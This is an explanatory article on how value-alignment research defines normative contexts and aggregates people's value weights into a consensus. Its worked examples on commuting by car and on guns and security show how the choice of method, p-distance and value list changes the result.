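# Normative contexts defined by available actions and shared interpretations of values

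## What the definition says and where it comes from

A normative context is a formal description of a situation where people must decide what to do. It lists the actions open to them and the values that bear on the choice, and it gives each action a score under each value. For example, someone choosing between lettuce and steak for dinner may pick the lettuce because it is healthier, more sustainable and cheaper, so the relevant values are health, sustainability and economy. Benevolence has little bearing on this choice, though it would matter a good deal at the scene of a road accident. Abia, Serramia and Alonso use the dinner example in *Finding our common moral values* (2025) to explain why a set of values has to fit the decision at hand.

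The definition comes from research on value alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) act in keeping with human values. An AI system may act for thousands of people who care about different things, so researchers look for ways to combine many people's value systems into one. A value system is a set of values together with one person's preferences among them. Researchers call this process aggregation and its result the consensus value system. A city that lets residents vote on part of its budget could use the same calculation to take account of those who did not vote. In either use, somebody must first decide which actions and values are up for discussion and what each value implies about each action, and a context is a record of those decisions.

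### The formal definition

In a master's dissertation on aggregation, Abia Alonso (2025) defines a context C as a set of available actions A plus a set of relevant values V, each with an interpretation. The interpretation is a pair of judgement functions, v+ and v−. Both take an action and return a number from −1 to 1:

v+, v− : A → [−1, 1]

v+(a) is the score for performing action a, and v−(a) is the score for not performing it. A positive score counts in favour, a negative one counts against, and zero is neutral. Abia Alonso calls v− the "negative evaluation" of an action, but in the rest of the framework it is the score for not performing the action rather than a tally of the action's bad points.

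The definition assumes that everyone in the context uses the same pair of functions for each value. Under this shared-interpretation assumption, people in the same context may disagree about how much health matters compared with economy, but not about how healthy the steak is.

One constraint ties the two functions together. For every action a,

v+(a) · v−(a) ≤ 0

The product of two numbers is positive only when both have the same sign, so a value cannot count in favour of both doing something and not doing it, or against both. Loyalty, for example, cannot count against both testifying in a trial and refusing to testify, even when the witness has a friend on each side of the case. The framework can represent that conflict only by splitting loyalty into two values, one for each friend.

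The definition avoids circularity if one first fixes the actions, then defines each value as a pair of functions on those actions, and then collects the values. The order matters because Abia Alonso defines a value within a context and a context by its values. A value in this sense exists only relative to a particular list of actions, so "health" at dinner and "health" in a hospital are different mathematical objects with the same name. For everyday use, the dissertation suggests asking what moral values are relevant given the available actions. Abia Alonso calls the definition flexible and leaves a more refined one to future research.

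The remaining ingredient belongs to the individual. Each person attaches a weight to each value, a number from 0 to 1 for how much it matters to them, and one person's weights sum to 1. The set V together with those weights is that person's value system. Abia Alonso illustrates it with three unnamed values and two actions:

| | v+(a1) | v−(a1) | v+(a2) | v−(a2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
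| Value 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Value 2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Value 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Everyone in the context shares the four columns of scores. Only the last column is personal. To get a person's overall judgement of an action, one multiplies each value's score by its weight and adds up the results:

J+(a) = w1 · v1+(a) + w2 · v2+(a) + w3 · v3+(a)

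and likewise J−(a) for not performing it. For performing a1 the sum is 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.35, and for not performing it −0.025. Performing a2 comes to −0.40 and skipping it to 0.20. This person should do a1 and leave a2 alone. Someone else, with weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, gets −0.29 for performing a1 and 0.21 for skipping it. The two people disagree about a1 although they accept every score in the table.

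The sign constraint applies to each value separately, so these weighted sums need not satisfy it. With weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the total is 0.28 for performing a1 and 0.06 for skipping it, so both are positive. Although values 1 and 2 conflict here, performing the action still has the higher total.

Aggregation then means finding the one set of weights closest to everybody's, measured either on the weights themselves or on the overall judgements they produce. The measure of closeness depends on a distance parameter p, from 1 to infinity. The calculation raises each person's gap from the consensus to the power p and adds up the results, so a larger p gives large gaps more influence. Abia Alonso illustrates this with the numbers 5, 9 and 10, where the consensus moves towards the outlier, 5, as p grows. The closest single number is the median, 9, when p = 1 and the mean, 8, when p = 2. When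 p = ∞, only the largest gap counts, and the answer is 7.5, halfway between the extremes.

### Judging acts and omissions

The separate function for omissions goes back to a debate in ethics about supererogation, or acts that go beyond the call of duty. According to *Supererogation* (2002) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate in non-religious ethics started only in 1958, with an article by the philosopher J. O. Urmson. Five years later, Roderick Chisholm published a conceptual scheme for ethics in which one judges every act twice, once for doing it and once for leaving it undone.

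Heroic acts show why doing an act and not doing it need separate judgements. *Praise, Blame, Obligation, and DWE*, by McNamara, describes a mail carrier who sees a child trapped in a burning building, understands the risk and goes in. She deserves praise, yet nobody could have blamed her for staying outside. *Supererogation* (2013), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, describes such an act as "good to do but not bad not to do". Chisholm also drew attention to the opposite case, acts that are bad to do although no duty forbids them, which he called offences. If v− were always equal to −v+, neither kind of act would fit the framework. For example, if the rescue scored 1, staying outside would score −1 and so count as equally bad.

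With three possible signs for performing an action and three for skipping it, there are nine combinations. The constraint removes two of them:

| | Skipping is good | Skipping is neutral | Skipping is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performing is good** | Excluded | Supererogation | The pattern of a duty |
| **Performing is neutral** | Credit only for refraining | Indifference | Blame only for failing to act |
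| **Performing is bad** | The pattern of a prohibition | Offence | Excluded |

The judgement functions v+ and v− keep only part of this tradition. On the classical analysis that McNamara sets out, a supererogatory act must also be optional, so the agent has no duty either to do it or to refrain, and praise and blame attach to the person who acts. The functions instead score actions, and the scores don't determine whether an action is obligatory.

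Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) supplied both the numbers and a separate account of obligation in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*. They wanted to help a policymaker choose the norms (obligations, permissions and prohibitions) that best fit a society's values. They defined a value as a pair of judgement functions, with the same range and constraint that the dissertation uses, and credited Chisholm for the idea that an action can be good or bad to perform or to skip. They add in a note that the two functions are independent, so one need not be the negative of the other.

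In the running example from Serramia and colleagues, people walking from one place to another find garbage in the way. Under the value of civility, cleaning it up scores 0.8 and not cleaning it up scores 0, because the garbage is not the walker's own. Under timeliness, cleaning it up scores −0.5 and not cleaning it up scores 0.5. Kicking the garbage aside scores −1 for civility and 1 for timeliness, and not kicking it aside scores 1 and −1 respectively. In their formula, an obligation promotes a value by half the difference between the score for performing the action (v+) and the score for skipping it (v−), so obliging people to clean up promotes civility by 0.4. If skipping had scored −0.8 instead of 0, the same obligation would have promoted civility by 0.8. They chose the scores by hand as an illustration and did not base them on measurements.

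Serramia and colleagues represented a society's values as a ranking. Abia Alonso replaced the ranking with weights, arguing that a ranking shows which value a person prefers but not how strongly. Someone who ranks civility above timeliness might care only slightly more about civility or might care about little else, and that difference can change how they act.

In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) set a close precedent for grouping actions and values into a context. They argue that any value system must include four elements: the values relevant to the matter under discussion, the alternatives people choose among, a relation that gives the degree to which each alternative promotes or demotes each value, and the individual's preferences over the values. The alternatives and their relation to the values, they write, "delimit a context".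 This is nearly the dissertation's definition, except that Lera-Leri and colleagues let each individual interpret the values in their own way, while assuming that everybody has the same list of values and faces the same alternatives. They give the example of respect at a funeral, where Western cultures see wearing black as a sign of respect and Asian cultures favour white.

Lera-Leri and colleagues combine both interpretations and preferences, using data from European countries and a Dutch municipality. Abia Alonso assigns interpretation to the context instead of the individual, so only the weights have to be combined.

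### Other ways to write down a context

Researchers in the same small field have also defined context without building values into it. Serramia and colleagues define a context as a set of facts that must hold before somebody can perform an action. For example, a walker can clean up garbage in the path if there is some in front of them, and can clean up all the garbage in view if they can see some. They give each pairing of context and action its own scores. Under civility, cleaning up what blocks the path scores 0.8 and cleaning up everything in view scores 1.

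Abia and colleagues, in a workshop paper a few months after the dissertation, make the context an explicit input to the judgement functions:

v+, v− : A × Con → [−1, 1]

Here Con is a possibly infinite set of contexts, each of which is a formula in some unspecified logical language. The score for performing action a in context c is v+(a, c). For example, if c is the fact that one has just witnessed a road accident, then under benevolence helping has a positive score and not helping has a negative score. The sign constraint now has to hold for every action in every context.

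In the dissertation, a context includes its values, whereas in the workshop paper a value is defined separately and takes contexts as inputs. This lets one compare how the same value scores the same act in two situations, which the dissertation's notation can't directly express. The dissertation's definition also leaves a value with no bearing on dinner out of V, but a value defined across all contexts would presumably stay on the list and give every dish a score of zero. Because it would still take up part of each person's weight, overall judgements would shrink towards zero, though the order of the dishes would stay the same as long as the other weights kept their proportions.

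Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, go further and let the meaning of a value change with the context. They define a value as a taxonomy, a diagram with an abstract concept such as fairness at the top, more specific interpretations below it, and computer-checkable conditions at the bottom. Each point in the diagram can have a number for its importance.

Osman and d'Inverno use the example of uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean a balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who asked for help and never offered any. In a second community, volunteers support older people, who usually ask for help without volunteering themselves, so this community took fairness to mean an even division of work among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno represent both communities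 with the same diagram but give each its own set of importance numbers. For the volunteers, the conditions about give and take get an importance of 0 and the condition about even workloads gets 0.9. In the worked example, the single mothers then see the volunteers' interpretation, like it, and add it to their own. They give it an importance of 0.7 and give 0.8 to keeping requests in proportion to offers.

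The dissertation's definition would give the mothers and the volunteers different values with the same label. Osman and d'Inverno instead treat the two readings as branches of one value. These treatments are more similar than they look, since importance numbers on two branches of fairness function much like weights on two separate values. The firmer disagreement is about who shares an interpretation. Osman and d'Inverno hold that there is no universal taxonomy for fairness, and in their example even three members of the single mothers' community have three different ones.

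### Choosing the values

Each of these definitions requires a list of values. Researchers call obtaining value systems value inference and divide it into three steps. Identification establishes which values are relevant in a context. Estimation establishes how much each value matters to each person, often from the choices people make and the reasons they give. Aggregation combines the individual results. If people interpret the values differently, estimation has to recover their interpretations as well as their preferences. According to Abia and colleagues, a shared interpretation makes estimation easier, because only preferences remain to be measured, but makes identification harder, because that step must produce agreed judgements as well as labels.

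In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues developed and tested a method for identifying values, which they named Axies after the Greek word for values. The method starts from a large collection of written opinions. They used two collections from Dutch consultations in spring 2020, in which citizens chose among policy options and could explain their choices. One had 59,461 opinions on lifting COVID-19 measures, and the other had 3,221 on the future energy policy of the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân.

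Six annotators, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers who worked on values, formed two groups of three. Each annotator first worked alone, reading opinions one at a time and listing the values behind them, with keywords for each value. A program chose each new opinion to be as different as possible from the earlier ones, so an annotator could reach a stable list in a little over an hour without reading tens of thousands of texts. The groups then spent around two hours on each topic merging their lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values, and wrote a defining goal for each value they kept. Mental health, for example, has the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress, and the goal of protecting and improving one's emotional and psychological well-being.

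Each of the four finished lists contains nine to fourteen values. The COVID-19 lists include autonomy, economic security and belonging to a group. The energy lists include landscape preservation, energy independence and distrust of large organisations. Liscio and colleagues compared the lists with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, a well-known general list that includes tradition, security, achievement and benevolence.

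Two policy experts, graduate students with a background in technology and policy making, rated all the values without knowing which list each came from. They judged whether knowing citizens' preferences about a value would help a policymaker in the given context. For both COVID-19 and energy decisions, they rated the values listed for that topic above those listed for the other topic and above Schwartz's. All four differences were large by the study's measure of effect size. The experts also found a few values useful outside their own topic, such as fairness and distrust from the energy lists, which they gave more than 3 out of 5 for COVID-19 decisions.

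A group of 72 crowd workers found Schwartz's general values clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the COVID-19 ones. But when the same workers labeled a sample of 100 opinions on each topic, they attached more values per opinion from the context-specific lists and agreed more about which values fitted. Liscio and colleagues take this as a sign that people interpret context-specific values more consistently. Agreement was still low for every list. It was poor on average for Schwartz's values and only fair for many of the context-specific ones.

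This is good evidence that a list made for a topic is more useful for decisions on that topic than a general one, but weaker evidence that a topic has one correct list. Two groups of annotators read the same opinions about COVID-19, and one arrived at fairness, care and control, while the other arrived at equality, conformity and acceptance of misbehaviour. Liscio and colleagues call the lists consistent because each value in one list shared at least some labelled opinions with a value in the other, which is a low standard. The set V therefore depends to some extent on who the annotators are, and in this study they were all highly educated, between 20 and 35, and living in the Netherlands.

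Agreeing on labels is also not enough for a shared interpretation in the dissertation's sense. Two workers can agree that an opinion expresses concern for mental health and still disagree about how much reopening nursing homes to visitors would serve it. Axies produces a name, some keywords and a goal for each value, but someone still has to specify v+ and v−. Someone also has to define the boundaries of the context before the method can begin, which Liscio and colleagues acknowledge is a significant challenge in itself. They note that the COVID-19 opinions they used came from residents and might miss the values of healthcare providers, whom they would treat as a different context.

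### The reasons for assuming a shared interpretation

Abia Alonso argues that aggregating the weights people give to a value such as security makes sense only if they share an interpretation of it. In the dissertation's example, Americans and Europeans have opposite understandings of security when it comes to carrying firearms. Merging the two gives an intermediate interpretation that neither group would have thought important to the question. Abia Alonso also objects that Lera-Leri and colleagues combine interpretations and preferences in separate calculations, even though the importance people give to a value depends on how they interpret it.

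Another reason for the assumption, according to Abia Alonso, is that it reflects real situations in which people hold the same core values but prioritise them differently. Abia Alonso grants that the assumption might appear restrictive, but cites moral foundations research in support, a branch of psychology that compares the moral concerns of people with different political views.

When people seem to disagree about what a value means, they may be using one label for several values. Abia Alonso proposes to separate them. For example, the context would contain private security and collective security instead of a single value of security with competing interpretations. Each would have its own pair of judgement functions, and a person who cares about only one could give the other a weight of zero. Identifying values would then require finding all the meaningful principles that guide people's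 decisions in the context, rather than a short list of broad terms. Abia Alonso sees existing methods as a starting point, since the names, keywords and goals that Axies produces can guide a common understanding of each value.

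## Commuting by car: three citizens who interpret values alike

When everyone in a context interprets the values alike, aggregation only has to combine their weights. That still leaves a choice of method, and Abia Alonso shows how much depends on it with a small example about urban planning. The context has one action, commuting by private car, and three values: individual freedom, environmentalism and transport efficiency. Driving scores +1 for freedom and −1 for environmentalism. It also scores −1 for transport efficiency, because the city's roads are too poor to carry all its commuters. Not driving scores 0 for every value, since someone who leaves the car at home might cycle, take the bus or work from home, and the scores would depend on which. (In one place the dissertation's text gives +1 for environmentalism, but its matrix and its results use −1.)

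Three citizens each give all their weight to one value. For short, call them the libertarian, the environmentalist and the planner.

| | Freedom | Environmentalism | Transport efficiency | Overall judgement of driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Environmentalist | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Planner | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

They agree on every score. The environmentalist accepts that driving is good for freedom, but gives freedom no weight.

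### Measuring the distance to a consensus

Both of Abia Alonso's methods look for the consensus closest to the three citizens, and both measure closeness with the p-distance. For two lists of numbers x and y, it is

d_p(x, y) = (|x1 − y1|^p + … + |xn − yn|^p)^(1/p)

When p = ∞, this is just the largest single gap. Working out the gaps shows why the closest number to 5, 9 and 10 changes with p:

| Candidate | Gaps from 5, 9 and 10 | Sum of gaps (p = 1) | Sum of squared gaps (p = 2) | Largest gap (p = ∞) |
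|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, the median | 4, 0, 1 | **5** | 17 | 4 |
| 8, the mean | 3, 1, 2 | 6 | **14** | 3 |
| 7.5, the mid-range | 2.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 6.5 | 14.75 | **2.5** |

Moving the consensus from 9 to 8 puts it one unit closer to one number and one unit further from the other two, so the sum of the gaps goes up. The sum of their squares goes down, because shrinking one gap from 4 to 3 subtracts 7, while widening the other two adds only 1 and 3.

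The ethical reading of these cases comes from *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016), which showed that three principles from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, are special cases of minimising a p-distance. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) then applied this kind of distance to value systems.

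The labels for p differ between papers. Abia Alonso calls p = 1 utilitarian, p = 2 egalitarian and p = ∞ fair, while *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) uses "egalitarian" for p = ∞. "Utilitarian" is also imprecise, because utilitarians add up how well people's lives go, whereas the p-distance adds up how far people's views are from the consensus.

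Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, discuss how to choose p for participatory budgets, in which residents vote on public spending. They suggest p = 1 when turnout is high and the voters represent the population, and p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a few people and little to most, such as replacing stairs with ramps. They call p = ∞ Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. They suggest a p between 1 and ∞ when poorer residents vote less, to give those residents more influence, but admit that the right number is hard to find.

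The last suggestion works only if poorer residents have unusual values. If their values are mostly typical, a larger p does nothing for them and may help a rich resident with unusual values.

### Matching weights or matching judgements

Abia Alonso's value-oriented aggregation finds the weights closest to the citizens' own, without using the scores. The three citizens' weights are symmetric, so for any p above 1 the closest weights are 1/3 for each value. With those weights, the consensus judgement of driving is 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3.

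Action-oriented aggregation looks for weights whose overall judgements of the actions are closest to the citizens' overall judgements. If the consensus weights are w1, w2 and w3, the consensus judgement of driving is

w1 − w2 − w3 = 2·w1 − 1

because the weights sum to 1. The citizens' judgements are +1, −1 and −1. Their median is −1, their mean is −1/3 and their mid-range is 0, so the weight on freedom has to be 0, 1/3 or 1/2. Abia Alonso reports these results:

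| | Consensus judgement | Freedom | Environmentalism | Transport efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p = 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| p = ∞ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At p = 1 the consensus matches the majority's view, and freedom gets no weight. At p = ∞ freedom gets half the weight, although only one citizen in three cares about it. The number of people on each side makes no difference at p = ∞, so if 999 citizens judged driving at −1 and one judged it at +1, the consensus would still be 0.

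The argument for matching judgements is that somebody will use the consensus to make decisions. Abia Alonso and colleagues call the principle minimal decision divergence, which means that decisions based on the consensus should be as similar as possible to those that each person's own value system would lead to. In a participatory budget, for example, the set of projects chosen using the consensus should be as close as possible to all the sets that would be chosen using each resident's own value system.

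Matching judgements is only a proxy for matching decisions, though. Suppose the city discourages driving whenever driving scores lower than not driving, which scores 0 here. Consensus judgements of −1 and −0.33 then lead to the same policy, the one that two of the three citizens would choose. Only p = ∞ gives a different result, a tie.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues apply the principle differently. Each person sets limits on how far an agreement may move from their own weights and interpretations, and people whose value systems are close enough form groups, each with its own consensus. This avoids imposing one answer on everyone, but it would handle the urban example badly. Three citizens who each put nearly all their weight on a different value are equally far apart in weights. If they all set the same limits, they form either one group or three, so the environmentalist and the planner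 cannot form a group without the libertarian, even though they agree about the car.

Abia Alonso recommends matching weights when nobody knows yet what the actions will be, as when a charity asks its donors about their priorities. Matching judgements suits a fixed list of actions, such as the projects in a participatory budget or the options in a disaster response.

### Why the methods agree at p = 2

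Both methods gave 1/3 for each value at p = 2, and Abia Alonso proves that this was no accident. When the method matches weights, it minimises the sum of squared gaps between the citizens' weights and the consensus. For freedom, that sum is

(1 − w1)² + (0 − w1)² + (0 − w1)²

The slope is zero at the minimum, so the gaps sum to zero: (1 − w1) + (0 − w1) + (0 − w1) = 0, which gives w1 = 1/3. The same step works for any value and any number of citizens, and it always gives the average of the citizens' weights for that value. These averages lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 because each citizen's weights do, so they are a valid set of weights.

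When the method matches judgements, the gap between citizen k and the consensus on action a is the sum over all values i of v_i(a) · (w_i^k − w_i), where w_i^k is citizen k's weight on value i. Setting the slope to zero gives one equation for each value i′:

Σ_a v_i′(a) · Σ_i v_i(a) · Σ_k (w_i^k − w_i) = 0

The innermost sum adds up the differences between each citizen's weight on value i and the consensus weight. If the consensus weight is the citizens' average, the sum is zero and the equation holds. Because an overall judgement is a weighted sum, averaging the citizens' judgements gives the same result as judging with their average weights.

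The two methods also share a solution when there are only two values or only two citizens. With two values, a citizen's gap in judgement is their gap in weight multiplied by v1(a) − v2(a), which is the same for everyone, so the same weights minimise both kinds of gap. With two citizens, the point halfway between them is a solution for both methods.

### How often they disagree otherwise

Abia Alonso ran simulations to see how much the choice of method matters in other cases. In one simulation with four citizens, five values, five actions and random numbers throughout, the methods gave clearly different results at p = 1. The second value ranked third, with a weight of 0.199, when the calculation matched weights, and last, with a weight of 0.055, when it matched judgements.

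A larger set of runs covered every combination of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 citizens with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 values, using one to ten actions for each. At p = 2, the methods always ranked the values in the same order. With at least three citizens and three values, the rankings matched in 52 of 160 runs at p = 1 and in 71 of 160 at p = ∞. Disagreement grew with the number of values. At p = 1, the rankings matched in 28 of 40 runs with three values and in none of the runs with ten.

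Small differences can change a long ranking, so Abia Alonso also counted the weights that differed by more than a fifth of an equal share. With ten values and five citizens at p = 1, about five of the ten weights differed by that much. So the choice of method often matters, at least for random numbers, though real people's weights and scores may be more orderly.

Some of the measured disagreement may also arise because, with four actions or fewer, several sets of weights can match the judgements equally well, and the computer reports just one of them. Ten values leave nine weights to find, since the tenth follows from the rest, but each action supplies two sets of scores, v+ and v−, so four actions supply only eight.

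### When many weights fit equally well

Abia Alonso argues that both methods have exactly one solution whenever p is greater than 1, and that in the worst case there might be "several nearby optimal solutions" at p = 1. The urban example contradicts both claims.

Take the matching of weights at p = 1. For each value, one citizen has a weight of 1 and two have a weight of 0, so the gaps from a consensus weight w add up to (1 − w) + 2w = 1 + w. Over the three values, the total is

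3 + w1 + w2 + w3 = 4

At p = 1, every possible set of weights has a total distance of 4, so equal weights tie with giving all the weight to freedom or all of it to transport efficiency. The dissertation reports equal weights for every p, but here they are one of infinitely many solutions.

Ties can also occur at p = ∞. Suppose one person has weights of 1, 0 and 0 and another has 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The first consensus weight must be 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5 to each person. The other two weights can then be anything that sums to 0.5, because their gaps won't exceed 0.5.

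In the urban example, matching judgements leaves different sets of weights tied at every p. The consensus judgement is 2·w1 − 1, so the citizens' judgements determine only w1, the weight on freedom. At p = 2, the weights (1/3, 2/3, 0), which give transport efficiency no weight, fit exactly as well as the equal weights in the table.

For p = 2, the consensus judgement is unique, but more than one set of weights produces it. The dissertation argues that there is a single solution because the function to minimise is strictly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. The squared distance has this shape as a function of the judgements. As a function of the weights, it is shaped like a trough with a line of lowest points, because different weights can produce the same judgement.

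The ties do no harm until the city uses the weights for something other than judging driving.

### Adding a second action

Suppose the city also considers cycling to work, and that cycling scores 0 for freedom, +1 for environmentalism and +0.5 for transport efficiency. At p = 1, all of the following weights fit the citizens' judgements of driving equally well, but they disagree about cycling:

| Freedom | Environmentalism | Transport efficiency | Driving | Cycling |
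|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The remedy is to include cycling in the calculation. The libertarian judges it at 0, the environmentalist at 1 and the planner at 0.5, so the mean is 0.5. At p = 2 the consensus has to satisfy

2·w1 − 1 = −1/3  and  w2 + 0.5·w3 = 1/2

Because the weights of the three values sum to 1, only two need to be found. The two actions give two independent equations, so the only solution is 1/3 for each weight.

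Adding a second action to the list would not always help. If taking a taxi, for example, scored the same for environmentalism as for transport efficiency, the city still could not distinguish the weights of those two values.

At p = 1, adding cycling also produces a single answer, with weights of 0, 0 and 1. The planner holds the median view on both actions, so the consensus matches the planner's value system. Environmentalism had a weight of 0.5 in the table of results for driving alone and now has a weight of 0, although no citizen's views have changed.

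Cycling makes no difference at p = ∞, where only the largest gap counts. Whatever the weights, some citizen has a gap of at least 1 on driving, and no gap on cycling can be larger than 1. Environmentalism and transport efficiency can therefore still split their half of the weight in any way.

The same problem appears when researchers try to infer a person's weights from their actions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) simulated drivers on a map based on part of Shanghai's road network. Each driver chose routes according to sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time), and the researchers used a program to estimate the driver's weights from those routes. Like the dissertation, the study assumes that people share roughly the same understanding of each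 value.

One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The program estimated them as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The estimated weights reproduced the driver's routes exactly, apart from ties between equally good routes, even though they included a concern for sustainability that the driver didn't have. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that driving on faster roads in the simulation also uses less fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver saving fuel often take the same road.

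The difference did show when they compared random pairs of routes, including bad ones. The estimated weights then correctly predicted the driver's preference 95% of the time. In their other simulation, firefighters balanced professionalism against saving lives no matter what. Those two values often favour different actions, and the program recovered the weights almost perfectly.

So the list of actions limits what anyone can learn about weights. If two values always favour the same actions, no amount of data on those actions will show which value people care about. A city that wants to know whether its residents object to cars because of pollution or traffic jams has to ask about something that affects only one of them, such as electric cars.

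### Who lists the values

The list of values matters as much as the list of actions. Suppose the context leaves out transport efficiency, and with it the planner, who cares about nothing else on the list. The remaining judgements are +1 and −1. At p = 2 the consensus moves from −0.33 to 0, so the city no longer has a reason to discourage driving. At p = 1 the consensus was −1, but now every judgement from −1 to +1 ties. Only the result at p = ∞ stays the same, because the highest and lowest judgements are still +1 and −1.

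If the planner stays, moving all of the planner's weight to environmentalism keeps the mean at −0.33, while moving it all to freedom raises the mean to +0.33. The planner may feel misrepresented by either choice, since neither value is what they care about.

Merging values can change the result even when no citizen leaves. Driving scores the same on environmentalism and transport efficiency, so an official might combine them into one value, such as public benefit. The environmentalist and the planner would then both give it all their weight. Matching judgements gives the same consensus judgement as before, since each citizen's judgement of driving is unchanged. Matching weights now gives −1 instead of a tie at p = 1, and 0 instead of −0.33 at p = ∞. Only its result at p = 2 is unchanged.

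This complicates Abia Alonso's proposal to split a disputed value into several precise ones. Splitting may describe people's views better, but it can also shift the consensus if the city matches weights at any p other than 2. Abia Alonso notes that values with overlapping judgements, like the two in this example, may influence aggregation, and leaves the question to future research.

### Combining values and combining people

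*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of aggregation, and the urban example involves both. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on a choice into one evaluation, while social aggregation combines different people's judgements or preferences. Abia Alonso's framework uses the weighted sum for moral aggregation and the p-distance for social aggregation.

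Baum and Slavkovik show how much can depend on moral aggregation alone, using the example of a content-moderation system that has to decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph. The picture shows a naked child, but it also documents the horrors of war and is in the public domain. In their illustration, one consideration favours removing the post and two favour leaving it up. If an acceptable option needs at least two considerations in its favour, only leaving the post up is acceptable. If any consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is acceptable. The two rules give different answers even though the system has not yet consulted a second person.

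A weighted sum is therefore a substantive choice too. It lets a large enough gain for one value make up for any loss to another, so it can't represent someone who thinks serious environmental harm rules an action out. It also conflicts with what Baum and Slavkovik consider a minimal condition, that adding a consideration in favour of an option should improve its evaluation. Suppose the libertarian comes to care a little about comfort, and driving scores +0.5 for comfort. Giving weight to comfort reduces the weight on freedom, so the libertarian's evaluation of driving falls below +1, even though there is now another consideration in its favour.

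Consensus weights look the same whether values conflict between people or within them. The urban example makes moral aggregation look trivial because the libertarian, the environmentalist and the planner each care about only one value. At p = 2, their consensus weights are 1/3 each. Three citizens who each gave 1/3 of their weight to each value would have the same consensus weights. They would all judge driving at −1/3, agreeing completely even though each felt torn. A city that sees only the consensus can't tell them from three single-minded people who disagree. It could tell from the squared gaps in judgement, which add up to 0 for the citizens who agree and 2.67 for those who disagree.

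Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation can't replace moral reasoning, because somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to represent them and which procedure to use. In the urban example, those decisions include whether to consult the planner, whether to match weights or judgements, and the value of p. Each can change the result, and the citizens' weights don't determine any of them.

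They also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some matters should be up to the individual and not the group. The libertarian could reasonably say that how a person gets to work is one of those matters. In Abia Alonso's framework, that objection can be represented only as weight on the value of freedom, and at p = 1 the other two citizens outvote the libertarian.

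## Guns and security: two citizens who interpret a value in opposite ways

The three commuters disagreed about driving even though they accepted the same scores. In disputes over guns, people may also disagree about the scores. Abia and colleagues imagine two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership for self-protection and the other wants strict gun control to reduce violence.

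Suppose both citizens give security a weight of 1, but carrying a gun scores +1 for security in one's interpretation and −1 in the other's. Averaging their views gives a consensus in which security has a weight of 1 and carrying a gun scores 0. Security is then all that matters, yet it has no bearing on carrying a gun, though both citizens would say it does. Abia and colleagues point out that someone can share the consensus priorities and still feel unrepresented, because the consensus is based on a different interpretation of security.

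The consensus view may be acceptable even though nobody holds it. None of the commuters held equal weights either, and a compromise usually differs from what each side wanted. The score of 0 even reflects that one person is for carrying guns and one is against. Averaging can, however, reverse a decision on which everybody agrees, which is a stronger reason to want a common interpretation.

### Two approvals and a rejection

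Two citizens weigh security and tradition in deciding whether to carry a gun. Citizen 1 thinks a gun protects its owner, and cares little that carrying one breaks with a local custom of going unarmed. Citizen 2 comes from a hunting family and sees guns as part of tradition. He or she also thinks that guns make people less safe, but gives security little weight. Not carrying a gun scores 0 on both values for both citizens.

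| | Weight on security | Weight on tradition | Score for security | Score for tradition | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.35 |
| Citizen 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.35 |
| Consensus from averages | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Citizen 1's overall judgement is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35, and citizen 2's is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35, so both approve of carrying a gun. The consensus judgement, calculated from the averages, is 0.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.25, which is against carrying a gun.

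This breaks the unanimity condition, which requires the consensus to approve any action that everyone approves. The condition is a form of the Pareto principle from economics. It seems modest, since it applies only when no one disagrees about the action.

Choosing the weights to match judgements would not help here. Averaging the interpretations gives carrying a gun a score of −0.25 for each value, so any weights that sum to 1 give a total of −0.25.

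The averages are misleading because they separate each citizen's weights from that citizen's scores. Multiplying the average weights by the average scores gives the mean of all four combinations, (0.35 + 0.35 − 0.85 − 0.85) / 4 = −0.25. The two values of −0.85 come from combining one citizen's weights with the other's scores, so they describe neither citizen.

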